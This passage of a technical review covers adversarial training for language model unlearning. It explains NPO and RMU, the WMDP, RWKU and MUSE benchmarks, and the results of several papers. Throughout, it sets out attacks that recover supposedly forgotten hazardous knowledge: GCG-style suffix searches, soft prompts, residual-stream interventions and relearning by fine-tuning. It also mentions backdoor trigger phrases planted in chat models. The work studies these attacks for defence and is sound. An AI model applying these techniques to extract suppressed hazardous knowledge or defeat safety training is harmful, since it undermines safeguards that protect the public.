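# Adversarial training in language model unlearning

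## How unlearning works and where an adversary can enter

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on some of its data. With large language models, the motives are mostly privacy (a person wants their details deleted), copyright (a model can reproduce passages of a novel) and safety (a model has learned biology that could help someone build a weapon). The clean solution is to retrain from scratch without that data, but this usually costs too much, so developers fine-tune the existing model and hope to approximate the result. Adversarial training adds an attack to that fine-tuning. While the model learns to withhold the knowledge, a search procedure repeatedly looks for ways to recover it, and the model learns to resist the ones it finds.

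Adversarial training is used because an unlearned model can fail a test of the knowledge and still reveal it when attacked. *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (Yuan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to forget J. K. Rowling. The model fails when a user asks who wrote Harry Potter, but names her when the user asks who created the world that has Diagon Alley in it. Fine-tuning on very little data can also recover the knowledge. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) unlearned hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters. The harmful answers returned after they fine-tuned the unlearned model for a single epoch on 20, 40 or 60 samples of the text it was supposed to have forgotten.

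The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) described successful unlearning as producing a model that cannot show the unwanted behaviour under extraction attacks, in unfamiliar settings such as a foreign language, or after a small amount of fine-tuning. It added that unlearning methods often fail to meet this standard.

### The objective, and three ways to fill it in

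Almost every method here starts from two collections of text. The forget set, D_f, holds the data whose knowledge should go. The retain set, D_r, stands for everything else. Training then minimises a weighted sum over the model's weights θ:

$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

The forget loss ℓ_f is low when the model no longer produces the forget-set material. The retain loss ℓ_r is low when the model still works on ordinary text. It is often the standard next-word prediction loss or a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions. The number λ sets the weight of the retain loss relative to the forget loss. Methods differ mainly in their choice of ℓ_f.

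**Gradient ascent (GA)** is the oldest and crudest method. Ordinary training raised the probability π_θ(y|x) that the model gives to text y after prompt x, so GA lowers it by minimising the average of log π_θ(y|x) over the forget set. This logarithm has no lower bound. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows with a toy classifier that the gradient stays roughly the same size even on an example the model has already forgotten, so each further step changes the model about as much as the last. In the paper's experiments, forgetting improved briefly, but then the model's general ability dropped towards zero and it produced gibberish, a failure the paper calls catastrophic collapse.

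Their fix, **negative preference optimization (NPO)**, adapts preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, but uses only the worse answers. It treats each forget-set text as a dispreferred answer, scored relative to a frozen copy of the original model, π_ref.

$$\ell_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\, \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

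The extra 1 inside the logarithm bounds the loss from below. The gradient is the GA gradient multiplied by a weight, 2π_θ^β / (π_θ^β + π_ref^β). At the start, the current model and the reference model are identical, so the weight is 1 and NPO begins exactly like GA. Once the model has cut the probability of a text to a hundredth of its original value, the weight is about 0.02 with β = 1, so that text has little further effect on training. With β = 0.1, the weight is still about 0.77. As β goes to zero, the weight approaches 1 and NPO becomes GA.

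Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a logistic-regression setting, GA drifts from the starting model linearly with the number of steps, while NPO drifts only logarithmically. They also tested a language model on TOFU, a set of 200 invented author biographies, which makes it possible to train a comparison model that never saw the biographies to be forgotten. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO with a retain loss produced a model that was statistically hard to distinguish from the comparison model and kept most of its general ability. Raising λ, the weight of the retain loss, from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and general ability, which would be unexpected if λ simply traded one for the other. Beyond 2, forgetting got worse.

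NPO's vanishing weight also matters for robustness. Once a text has become improbable in the forget set's wording, training on it nearly stops, even if the model can still produce the same fact in another way.

**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)**, introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), defines its losses on latent activations, the vectors passed between layers, rather than on output probabilities. It uses one chosen layer and a fixed random direction u. The forget loss is the squared distance between the model's activations at that layer on hazardous text and c·u, where c is a scaling constant. The retain loss is the squared distance between the new and original activations on harmless text, for which the paper used Wikipedia articles. Only the chosen layer and the two before it need updating. After training, hazardous text produces meaningless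 activations at the chosen layer, so the later layers receive little usable information.

Both NPO and RMU are still in use. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) gives the NPO loss in the form above and describes it as stabilised gradient ascent. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) builds its method on RMU.

### Adversarial training as a game between two loops

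The idea of training against an attacker comes from image classification, where a change too small to notice can make a network mistake one object for another. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the defence in a form that nearly all later work reuses:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\delta \in S} \; L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

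For a given image x with label y, the inner loop searches for the perturbation δ, within an allowed set S, that maximizes the loss L. The outer loop then adjusts the weights to make this worst-case loss low. If the outer loop succeeds completely, no perturbation in S can make the network misclassify x. This guarantee does not cover perturbations outside S.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which runs as follows.

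1. Pick a random starting perturbation inside the allowed set.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ. This is the direction in which the loss climbs fastest.
3. Move δ a short step in that direction.
4. If δ has left the allowed set, move it back to the nearest point inside. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then update the weights on the perturbed example.

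Suppose the perturbation budget is 1, meaning that δ may have a length (L2 norm) of at most 1, and δ is currently (0.9, 0). A step of length 0.5 in the direction (0.6, 0.8) takes it to (1.2, 0.4), whose length is about 1.26. The projection then shrinks δ to length 1 without changing its direction, which gives about (0.95, 0.32). The step has turned δ towards a more damaging direction, and the projection has kept it within the budget. With a single step and no random start, the procedure reduces to the fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, at least when the budget limits the change to each pixel separately.

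All of this depends on the inner loop finding something close to the true worst case. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting PGD 100,000 times from random points around individual images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence for small image networks, but it doesn't necessarily apply to language models. Their networks also remained vulnerable after training. Against their strongest attacks, the best network kept over 89% accuracy on handwritten digits but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

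Unlearning changes what the adversary wants. It is no longer after a mistake; it is after the *right* answer, the one the model should have lost. That answer makes the forget loss high, so the game becomes:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \ell_f(\theta, \delta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

The inner maximum is the adversarial term, and ε is the perturbation budget. In this form, δ enters only the forget loss, and the retain loss is computed on unperturbed text and weights. Some papers write the same game with the signs reversed. In Yuan and colleagues' version, for example, the attacker lowers the prediction loss on the forgotten answer and the model is trained to raise it.

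Adding an adversary also addresses the weakness in NPO noted above. If the adversary finds a perturbation that makes the forgotten text probable again, the weight on that text rises and training can continue to suppress it.

### Three places for the perturbation

In the formula, δ can enter at the input, in the activations or in the weights, and each choice corresponds to a different kind of attacker.

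An ordinary user acts on the **input** by writing prompts. The user may rephrase the question, as in the Rowling example, or search for an adversarial suffix, a string of real tokens added to the end of the question. PGD is hard to apply to text because tokens are discrete, so a word cannot be moved slightly in the direction of the gradient. A trainer can search over tokens anyway, which is slow, or optimise a soft prompt, a sequence of continuous input vectors that need not correspond to any words. Someone typing into a chat window cannot enter a soft prompt, because that takes direct access to the vectors the model computes from text, which in practice means having a copy of the model.

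Someone who runs that copy on their own hardware can also alter the model's activations while it is working. In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a LessWrong post, removing a direction from an RMU model's residual stream (the running vector that each layer reads and adds to) restored the model's coherence on hazardous topics without retraining. It also recovered a large part of the lost knowledge, though not all of it.

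Most people who train against activation perturbations ultimately want to defend against prompts. Yuan and colleagues reason that any adversarial query must perturb the activations somewhere, so a model trained to withstand perturbations there need not be trained on every possible query. This approach is convenient because activations are continuous and PGD works on them directly. But a small ball around the normal activations at one layer will contain many perturbations that no prompt could produce, and it may miss the large one that a very strange prompt does produce. The assumption that this training protects against prompts therefore has to be tested by experiment. Targeted latent adversarial training, which optimises the activation perturbation towards one specified unwanted output, is the best-known method that relies on it.

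To change the **weights**, an attacker must be able to fine-tune the model. The attack, called relearning, briefly fine-tunes an unlearned model to bring back the forgotten knowledge. Fan and colleagues define it as finding a weight change δ, starting from the unlearned weights, that minimises a relearning loss on a small subset of the forget set. This loss can be the forget loss with its sign flipped or the ordinary next-word prediction loss. Adversarial training with this attack in the inner loop, and a cap on the size of δ, is very close to sharpness-aware minimization, an existing technique that trains for low loss at the worst nearby point in weight space.

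The cap is somewhat questionable when the adversary changes a model's weights. In image work, a cap makes sense because a person would notice a large enough change to the image. But someone fine-tuning a downloaded model has no reason to keep the weight change small and can continue for as long as they can afford the electricity.

If the fine-tuning data in a relearning attack contains the answers, the model may have learned them afresh, so the result is weak evidence of what the unlearning left behind. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) therefore compares fine-tuning on the forget set with fine-tuning on the retain set and on Wikipedia text that has almost no overlap with the hazardous material, using between 5 and 1,000 examples. Knowledge that returns after training on the unrelated Wikipedia text must have been in the weights already.

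Security researchers more often sort attackers by how much they know. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) use the usual three categories: a black-box attacker who can only send queries, a gray-box attacker who also knows things like the model family or the unlearning method, and a white-box attacker with full access. They note that most published evaluations assume a black-box attacker. That assumption is wrong for an open-weight model, since anyone can download the weights. Li and colleagues left fine-tuning after unlearning out of their threat model because a company serving a closed model can always unlearn immediately before release. They said that their work does not address relearning in open models.

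### What WMDP, RWKU and MUSE measure

Li and colleagues published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark together with RMU. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge that is related to dangerous material or leads up to it, because publishing the dangerous material itself would help people who want to misuse it. The model's answer to each question is the option, from A to D, to which it assigns the highest probability. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored 63.7% on the biology part and 44.0% on the cyber part. After RMU, it scored 31.2% and 28.2%. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, although the loss was much larger in the related subjects of virology and computer security.

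Those figures should be compared with 25%, the average score from random guessing. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports that the biology part has 1,273 questions, so a model that guesses every answer will score between roughly 22.6% and 27.4% about 95% of the time. RMU's 31.2% is close to chance but clearly above it. If a model's score rises from 25% to 27% after an attack, the change could easily be luck, but luck could not explain a rise to 45%.

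Chance is an imperfect target, though. A model so badly damaged that it always answers A will also score about 25%, so a WMDP score means little without an MMLU score beside it. A score far below 25% would be suspicious as well, because a model can consistently avoid the right answer only if it can still identify that answer. Kang, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Imperative*, name two standards for accuracy on forgotten data: it should match that of a model that never saw the data, or fall to random guessing. These may well differ on WMDP, because a model that never read a virology paper could still use school biology to rule out an implausible option, and so score above 25%.

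RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge, requires open-ended answers. The developer receives only the name of a target, such as a famous author, and has to generate a forget set. The benchmark then tests the model with fill-in-the-blank items, direct questions and adversarially worded questions. Further questions check that the model still knows neighbouring facts, and separate tests cover reasoning, truthfulness, factuality and fluency. The main score is ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears, in order, in the model's answer. ROUGE-L has no 25% floor, so a model that produces gibberish scores near zero and appears to have forgotten perfectly. Kang and colleagues point out that a model can also score low while expressing the supposedly forgotten knowledge in other words.

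MUSE tests whether a model can unlearn particular news articles or a series of books, and measures both what it forgets and what it retains. This is closer to responding to a copyright complaint than to reducing a weapons risk. A good result on MUSE is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on WMDP, where the aim is to remove a whole field of knowledge using a limited sample of documents.

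### Four different things a result can show

Papers on unlearning use "robust" for several findings that do not imply one another. Researchers may show that a model scores lower on plain questions, that its scores stay low under adversarial prompts, or that they stay low after fine-tuning. They may also claim that the knowledge is absent from the weights.

RMU did well on plain questions, as the WMDP scores show. Early evidence on adversarial prompts was promising but limited. Li and colleagues took one biology question and one cyber question and ran GCG, a gradient-guided search for an adversarial suffix, against the original and unlearned versions of Yi-34B, a larger open model. The search broke the original model in under 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* recounts that the same group's experiments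 also showed that fine-tuning on the whole forget set could bring the hazardous capabilities back.

The LessWrong experiment recovered much of the knowledge from an RMU model with one intervention on the residual stream, so at least that much of it was still there, in a form that a linear probe could not read. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the right answer directly from the activations, and the probes did only slightly better than guessing at every layer. That result alone therefore doesn't show that the knowledge was removed.

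Strictly, knowledge is absent from a model only if the model is equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. Shankar and colleagues call this true forgetting and distinguish it from behavioural suppression, where the model only stops outputting the knowledge, and attenuation, where the internal representation is weakened but still present. They find that none of the gradient-based families they review reaches true forgetting, and conclude that WMDP, RWKU and MUSE cannot certify it. Researchers still dispute how much knowledge a hardened model has lost and how much is only hidden more deeply. For the fictional authors in TOFU, a researcher can train the comparison model and check. For hazardous biology in an off-the-shelf model like Zephyr-7B, there is usually no comparison model, so the evidence for absence has to come from failed attacks, which are informative only to the extent that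 the attacks were strong.

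## What learned prompts recover, and training against them

Someone had to think of the Diagon Alley question that gets J. K. Rowling's name out of a model trained to forget her. An optimiser can instead find a learned prompt by searching for the input that makes the forgotten answer most likely, and the attacker attaches this prompt to an ordinary question. This tests unlearning more systematically than handwritten questions do, and the same search can serve as the adversary during training.

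### Searching for a suffix

Yuan and colleagues call their version the Dynamic Unlearning Attack. It adapts GCG, the gradient-guided suffix search that Li and colleagues had tried against RMU. Given a question x and its forgotten answer y, the attack looks for a suffix q that minimises

$$-\sum_{i} \log p(y_i \mid x, q, y_{<i})$$

The search tries to find a suffix that makes each token of the answer as probable as possible, given the question and the answer so far. At each step, it uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, runs the model on each candidate and keeps the best one. Yuan and colleagues optimise a single suffix over several questions at once, so that it has some chance of working on others.

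Yuan and colleagues tested ten copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, each trained with NPO to forget a different target from RWKU. The attacker ran the search either on the unlearned model or only on the original model from before unlearning. They then tried the suffix on the questions used in the search, on new questions about the same target, and on questions about targets not used in the search. For comparison, GPT-4 wrote an equal number of attack questions without optimisation.

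The largest gain over asking the questions plainly was 15.25 points. The attack did best when the attacker had both the unlearned model and the test questions. It did worse on new questions and new targets, though it still beat GPT-4's questions. Suffixes found on the original model were almost as effective as those found on the unlearned one, and they were more effective on new questions about the same target. Hiding the unlearned weights therefore gives little protection if the original model is public.

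Yuan and colleagues claim in their abstract to recover unlearned knowledge in 55.2% of the questions without access to the unlearned model's parameters, though their introduction gives the figure as 54%. Either figure is hard to reconcile with a largest gain of 15.25 points. The claim is based on curves of ROUGE-L recall, RWKU's measure of overlapping wording, plotted on an axis that starts at 40. Elsewhere in the paper, NPO lowers Llama-3-8B-Instruct's forget-set score from 76.9 to 40.3 without an attack. So 55.2 appears to be the total score under attack, made up of about 40 points that NPO never removed and about 15 that the suffix restored. The score also isn't a count of questions, since a half-complete answer earns partial credit.

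That reading is an inference from the numbers. If it is right, unlearning removed about 37 points and the best attack restored roughly two fifths of them. This weakness is serious, but smaller than the abstract suggests.

The search objective also contains the correct answer, so a suffix optimised on the test questions could work partly by hinting at the answers. Using one suffix for many questions limits this. New questions about the same target are only a partial check, because many questions about Rowling have "J. K. Rowling" as their answer. Tests on new targets are the least affected by this problem, and the models resisted better in those tests.

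### Soft prompts, and whether they reveal an answer or supply it

In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) attacked unlearned models with vectors instead of words. They froze the model's weights, appended between 1 and 20 vectors to the question, and optimized the vectors by gradient descent. They set no perturbation budget.

An attacker who uses soft prompts is stronger than one who types text. Someone writing a text suffix for Llama 2 must choose one of 32,000 tokens for each position, while a soft-prompt attacker can use any list of 4,096 numbers. Every text suffix corresponds to some soft prompt of the same length, so the best soft prompt is at least as effective as the best text. It is also far easier to find, because the attacker can follow the gradient directly instead of testing tokens one by one. Schwinn and colleagues needed an average of nine steps to get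 safety-trained chat models to begin a compliant response, and they estimated that their attack was four orders of magnitude faster than comparable token searches.

Schwinn and colleagues mainly tested their attack on unlearning with a Llama 2 model that its developers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. They wrote 55 short questions with GPT-4's help and counted a response as correct if it contained the right keyword. They optimised the soft prompt only to make the model produce an affirmative opening that did not include the answer. When asked for the name of Harry's godfather, the unlearned model described a different novel without the attack but named Sirius Black with it.

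| Model and method | Attempts per question | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, plain question | 1 | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, plain question | 1 | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, repeated random sampling | 100 | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model, soft prompt optimised on the same questions | 100 | 30.9% |
| Unlearned model, soft prompt optimised on other questions | 100 | 28.6% |

The soft prompt raised the unlearned model's score from 3.6% to 30.9%. Comparing this with the original model's 34.5% isn't fair, because the original model had one attempt at each question, while the unlearned model had 100, and the attack also read candidate answers from the intermediate layers at every attempt. When the attack used only the final layer's output, its best score was 25.5%.

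Random sampling without an adversarial prompt reached 27.8%, although Schwinn and colleagues got that figure by choosing the sampling temperature that worked best on these same questions. Asking a hundred times was enough to recover much of what this model had supposedly forgotten. The soft prompt mainly made correct answers more frequent. The model was right in 9.7% of the attempts where the attack triggered the affirmative opening, compared with 3.6% of ordinary samples. An attacker who didn't already know the answer would still have to pick it out from many wrong ones, so the result is better evidence of what remains in the model than of what an attacker could learn from it.

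When a learned prompt produces the right answer, it may have drawn out knowledge the model still holds, or it may have supplied the answer itself. For example, any competent model would name Rowling if the prompt stated that she wrote Harry Potter, so its answer would not be evidence that it had retained the fact. A soft prompt has more than enough capacity to supply an answer in the same way, in a form nobody can read.

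Two features of the experiment suggest that the learned vectors weren't supplying the answers. The optimisation target left out the answer, so the gradient contained no information about it. If the vectors were carrying answers, using more of them or tailoring prompts to each question should also have helped, but one vector generally did better than 20, and a single universal prompt did better than a separate prompt for each question. Schwinn and colleagues think the larger attacks overfit to producing the affirmative opening.

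The most direct control is to optimise a universal prompt on some questions and test it on others, since a prompt is unlikely to contain the answer to a question it wasn't optimised on. When a quarter of the questions were used for optimisation, the best prompt recovered 28.6% of the remaining answers (12 of 42). When half were used, the figure was 17.9% (5 of 28). With so few questions, the difference between the two splits could be chance, but even the lower figure is well above 3.6%.

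The control doesn't rule out guessing. An affirmative opening pushes the model to name something, and a hundred attempts give it many chances to produce a famous name. Asked about the three-headed dog in the first book, the attacked model produced emoji and false starts before "Fluffy". Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the attack makes the model hallucinate more. One way to check would be to run the same attack on a model that was never trained on the books.

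TOFU makes that check possible because its authors are invented. Schwinn and colleagues attacked Llama 2 models that had learned the TOFU biographies and then unlearned 1% of them, using GA with and without a retain loss. They scored answers with ROUGE-1, which measures how many individual words an answer shares with the reference. The attack raised the score from 0.28 for plain GA, and 0.26 for GA with the retain loss, to between 0.49 and 0.54. Prompts optimised on other questions still gave 0.46 to 0.52. Invented facts are harder to guess than Harry Potter names, but any fluent answer will share some words with the reference, often by repeating the question. Schwinn and colleagues give no attacked score for a model that never saw the biographies, so it is unclear how much of the rise comes from recovered biography and how much from a damaged model writing proper sentences again.

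### When the search has no gradient to follow

Yuan et al. and Schwinn et al. both relied on informative gradients, which an RMU model may not provide. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham et al., 2024) explains mathematically why a suffix search such as GCG struggles on RMU models.

GCG decides which tokens to try by calculating how the attack loss J would change if it altered the token at position i. In symbols, this is the gradient of J with respect to e_i, the vector that encodes the choice of token. The calculation has to pass through layer l, the one where RMU pushes activations on hazardous text towards the fixed vector c·u. Suppose the unlearning has worked almost perfectly, so that the activations there are c·u + ε for every token of a hazardous question, with only a small error ε. Both c and u were fixed before training,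 so changing a token can only change ε. Writing g for all the layers after l, the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_{e_i} J \approx \nabla_{e_i} (J \circ g)(c\,u + \varepsilon)$$

and Dang and colleagues argue that this approaches zero as ε does. Every replacement token then looks about as useless as every other, and the search has little to guide it.

Their measurements support the starting assumption. In Zephyr-7B, the activations on hazardous text aligned more closely with u as c grew, and almost perfectly for most samples at large c. As evidence for the conclusion, they cite Li and colleagues' failed search on two questions, which fits the derivation but doesn't show that the gradient caused the failure.

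The argument also has a gap, because an error that stays very close to zero can still rise and fall steeply. And the assumption covers only inputs that the early layers still treat as hazardous text, so a suffix that disguised the question well enough would escape the redirection. The derivation implies only that a search following local gradients is unlikely to find such a suffix, not that none exists.

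A failed search on an RMU model is therefore weak evidence of forgetting. RMU changes three layers, and the layers after them could still hold every fact about virology even if the gradient at the input vanished. Researchers who work on adversarial attacks call this problem gradient obfuscation. Li and colleagues recorded 2,500 search steps without success, a result about equally likely whether the knowledge was gone or was intact but out of the search's reach.

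A better test would avoid the unlearned model's own gradients. Yuan and colleagues did this by finding suffixes on the original model, whose gradients RMU has not changed, but they attacked models unlearned with NPO and its hardened variant, not with RMU. Intervening on the activations, as the LessWrong experiment did, also avoids the problem.

### Training against learned prompts

The direct defence is to run the suffix search in the inner loop and train the model on whatever it finds. Mazeika and colleagues did this for refusal, training a chat model to turn down harmful requests, and named the method R2D2. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, kept almost the same objective but replaced the suffix with small changes to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens at the model's input. For a harmful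 request x, a refusal y and a harmful answer ŷ, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) - \log \pi_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary text}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The adversary chooses δ to make the harmful answer as likely as possible. The outer loop then raises the probability of the refusal and lowers that of the harmful answer, and the last term preserves ordinary ability. In R2D2, δ is a string of tokens. In CAT, by Xhonneux and colleagues, δ shifts the embedding of every token in the prompt, within an L2 budget set relative to the average size of the model's embeddings. CAT finds δ in ten gradient steps, and by their count the whole training run takes about a 300th of the compute that R2D2 does.

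The term that lowers the probability of ŷ is gradient ascent under attack, so it looks easy to carry over to unlearning. The refusal term is harder to adapt. In the experiments, y was always the same short apology, but a model that has forgotten a fact should presumably answer as if it had never learned it, and no stock sentence can serve as y in that case.

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the models on 40 harmful requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. GCG succeeded against Zephyr-7B on 75% of them before adversarial training and 5% after. Against PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request, the success rate fell from 87.5% to 10%. Mistral-7B benefited less, with PAIR's success rate falling only from 90% to 77.5%.

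The gains came from the adversary, since GCG's success rate moved by only 2.5 points in either direction when Xhonneux and colleagues ran a preference-based variant of their method without the attack. They also found that robustness to embedding attacks correlated with robustness to GCG at 0.99, although the reported p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation of that size would give with only four models.

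They also ran an embedding attack with the budget removed, a check that the work on RMU lacks, and it broke every model they had trained. This shows that an attack could still use the gradients, so the resistance to GCG was not simply gradient obfuscation. It also means that the training offers no real protection against someone who has the weights and can use soft prompts as Schwinn and colleagues did.

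R2D2 resisted GCG completely in the same tests, but it became less helpful in a way that standard benchmarks did not measure. It answered only 42.5% of a set of harmless requests phrased as commands, such as "Tell me a story", and would often comply with the same request if it began "Could you please". The model had partly learned to refuse requests because they were phrased as commands. Similarly, if all the forget-set questions in unlearning share a style, the model might learn to suppress answers to questions in that style and still keep the facts.

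None of these experiments with R2D2 or CAT measured forgetting. Xhonneux and colleagues did test NPO, but only as a comparison without an adversary, and it changed GCG's success rate by at most 2.5 points. They suggest unlearning as future work.

Embedding perturbations have had only one small test in unlearning itself, by Yuan and colleagues. Their defence, latent adversarial unlearning, normally perturbs activations deeper in the model, which roughly halved the gain from their suffix attack. When they perturbed the embedding layer of one Llama-3 model instead, the defence was "entirely ineffective" at improving forgetting. They attribute this to the perturbation altering the whole prompt, whereas a real attack only adds a suffix. But CAT also alters the whole prompt, and it does protect against suffixes. The size of the perturbation may explain the result better. Activations tend to grow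 with depth, so if Yuan and colleagues used the same budget at every layer, a perturbation that was modest at layer 4 could have swamped the embeddings. It is hard to tell from a single model.

In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (LIRA), Easley and Farquhar (2025) instead train the model to change how it represents a harmful instruction, so that its later layers process something close to a harmless one. For each harmful instruction, the training loss compares the model's predictions with those the original model makes for a paired harmless instruction. They also block the gradients that would let the model lower this loss by adjusting only how it processes the response.

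The adversarial version, AdLIRA, uses different layers of the same network as attacker and defender. It trains the middle third of the layers to map harmful instructions onto harmless ones, then freezes those layers and trains the first third to find new internal representations that bring the harmful output back. The two phases alternate. Unlike CAT's adversary, AdLIRA's has no norm budget, so it can search for representations far from the normal ones, but it is limited to what gradient descent can find.

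Easley and Farquhar attacked Gemma 2 9B with PEZ, a search that optimises vectors and maps them to real tokens. PEZ succeeded 57.1% of the time against the released model, 19.0% after LIRA and 1.5% after AdLIRA. When the attacker could set the embeddings freely, the success rates were 95.3%, 75.0% and 49.2%. Adversarial training helped against both kinds of attack, but about half of the embedding attacks still succeeded against AdLIRA.

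For unlearning, Easley and Farquhar used LIRA without this adversary. They had no paired instructions because, as they point out, it is easier to collect examples of bioweapons knowledge than to say how an ignorant model would have replied. The missing refusal poses the same difficulty for CAT. They instead trained a classifier to predict, from the instruction's representation two thirds of the way through the network, whether the instruction belongs to the forget domain. They then trained the model to defeat the classifier, retrained the classifier, and repeated the process. This is adversarial in a sense, but the classifier is trained only to recognise the topic, and no step in the loop attempts to recover an answer.

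On TOFU, the method lowered Gemma's multiple-choice accuracy on the forgotten authors by 19.8 points, close to RMU's 21.6, with almost no effect on general ability. Models trained with it also forgot much of WMDP's cyber material but kept ordinary computing knowledge. In the main experiments, Easley and Farquhar tested the unlearned models with ordinary questions and used the learned prompts only on the models they had trained against jailbreaks. They caution that the method does not stop an attacker who can fine-tune the model, and that dangerous knowledge may still be in the weights in a form the model cannot express.

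## Targeted latent adversarial training, tested with and without the adversary

Easley and Farquhar used an activation adversary for jailbreaks but not for unlearning. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues had already used one for unlearning in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024; journal version 2025). They took three existing unlearning methods and compared each with and without an adversary that perturbs latent activations to bring the forgotten text back.

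### Steering towards the forgotten text

To describe an attack on the activations, Sheshadri and colleagues cut the model in two at some layer. The first part, f, is a feature extractor that turns a text x into activations, one vector per token. The second part, g, is a head that turns those activations into predictions. Ordinary adversarial training perturbs x before it enters f. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs what f passes to g:

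$$\min_\theta \sum_i L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here y is the output the developer wants, and θ covers the weights of both parts.

LAT began with an untargeted adversary, which chooses δ to maximise the same loss that the model minimises:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, whose preprint came first, used LAT to defend against failures for which they had no triggering examples. That makes sense when the developer doesn't know what might go wrong. In unlearning the developer does know, because the forget set spells it out. A targeted adversary uses this information. It takes a specific unwanted output ỹ and looks for the perturbation that makes it most likely:

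$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\, \tilde{y}_i\big)$$

The outer loop then trains the model to behave well with that perturbation in place.

An untargeted adversary can succeed in useless ways. If its only objective is to stop a model from refusing, a perturbation that produces gibberish is enough. Sheshadri and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted adversaries by training Llama-3-8B to refuse harmful requests. The untargeted version was comparable or slightly worse against most jailbreaks, but much worse against GCG and against an attack in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer.

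That comparison covers only refusals, and it applies to some unlearning methods more than others. With gradient ascent, the developer has no preferred output and only wants certain text to become less likely. An adversary that steers the model away from what the developer wants is then nearly the same as one that steers it towards the forget set.

With RMU, the model and the targeted adversary optimise different losses. An untargeted adversary could raise RMU's forget loss by pushing the activations away from the target c·u, whether or not this helped the model recall any virology. The targeted adversary instead searches for activations from which the later layers can predict the hazardous text. RMU with a targeted adversary is therefore no longer strictly a min-max game, because a low loss for the model doesn't imply a high loss for the adversary.

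Sheshadri and colleagues also found that perturbing a model's activations during training can protect it against a prompt that nobody anticipated. Their most direct evidence comes from five chat models in which other researchers had planted a secret phrase that made the model comply with harmful requests. They trained each model to prefer harmless answers, with and without LAT, but never used the phrase in training. They then scored the safety of its answers when the phrase was present. The average score was −9.3 before training, −6.3 after preference training alone and 1.9 with LAT added. However, a reaction to one phrase is probably easier to find and train away than knowledge of a whole subject.

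### Where the perturbation goes

The adversary uses projected gradient descent on the residual stream, with a cap on the L2 norm of δ. When the training data paired a prompt with a good and a bad response, Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed only the prompt positions, because the attacker and the model are optimised on different responses. They usually got better results by attacking several layers at once, each with its own cap, and settled on four evenly spaced layers. For jailbreaks on Llama 2, these were layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. They chose the cap by trying several values.

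The WMDP forget set contains only documents, with no prompts or responses. The published loss for this case adds δ to the activations of all the text so far while the model predicts the next token. As with soft prompts, the attack may supply an answer instead of eliciting what the model knows. The adversary is optimised on the same words the model has to predict, and it can change thousands of numbers at each position. It might find a perturbation that restores the model's access to what it knows about a virus, or one that more or less encodes the next word. Training against the second kind would teach the model to ignore hints, which isn't the same as forgetting. A tight limit on the size of δ makes it harder to encode the answer, but the objective doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of perturbation.

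### Adding the adversary to gradient ascent

GA-LAT is the simpler of the two methods that Sheshadri and colleagues built for WMDP. The adversary minimises the ordinary next-word prediction loss on the forget text. With the perturbation still in place, the model minimises

$$\ell_f = -\sum_j \log\big(1 - p_j\big)$$

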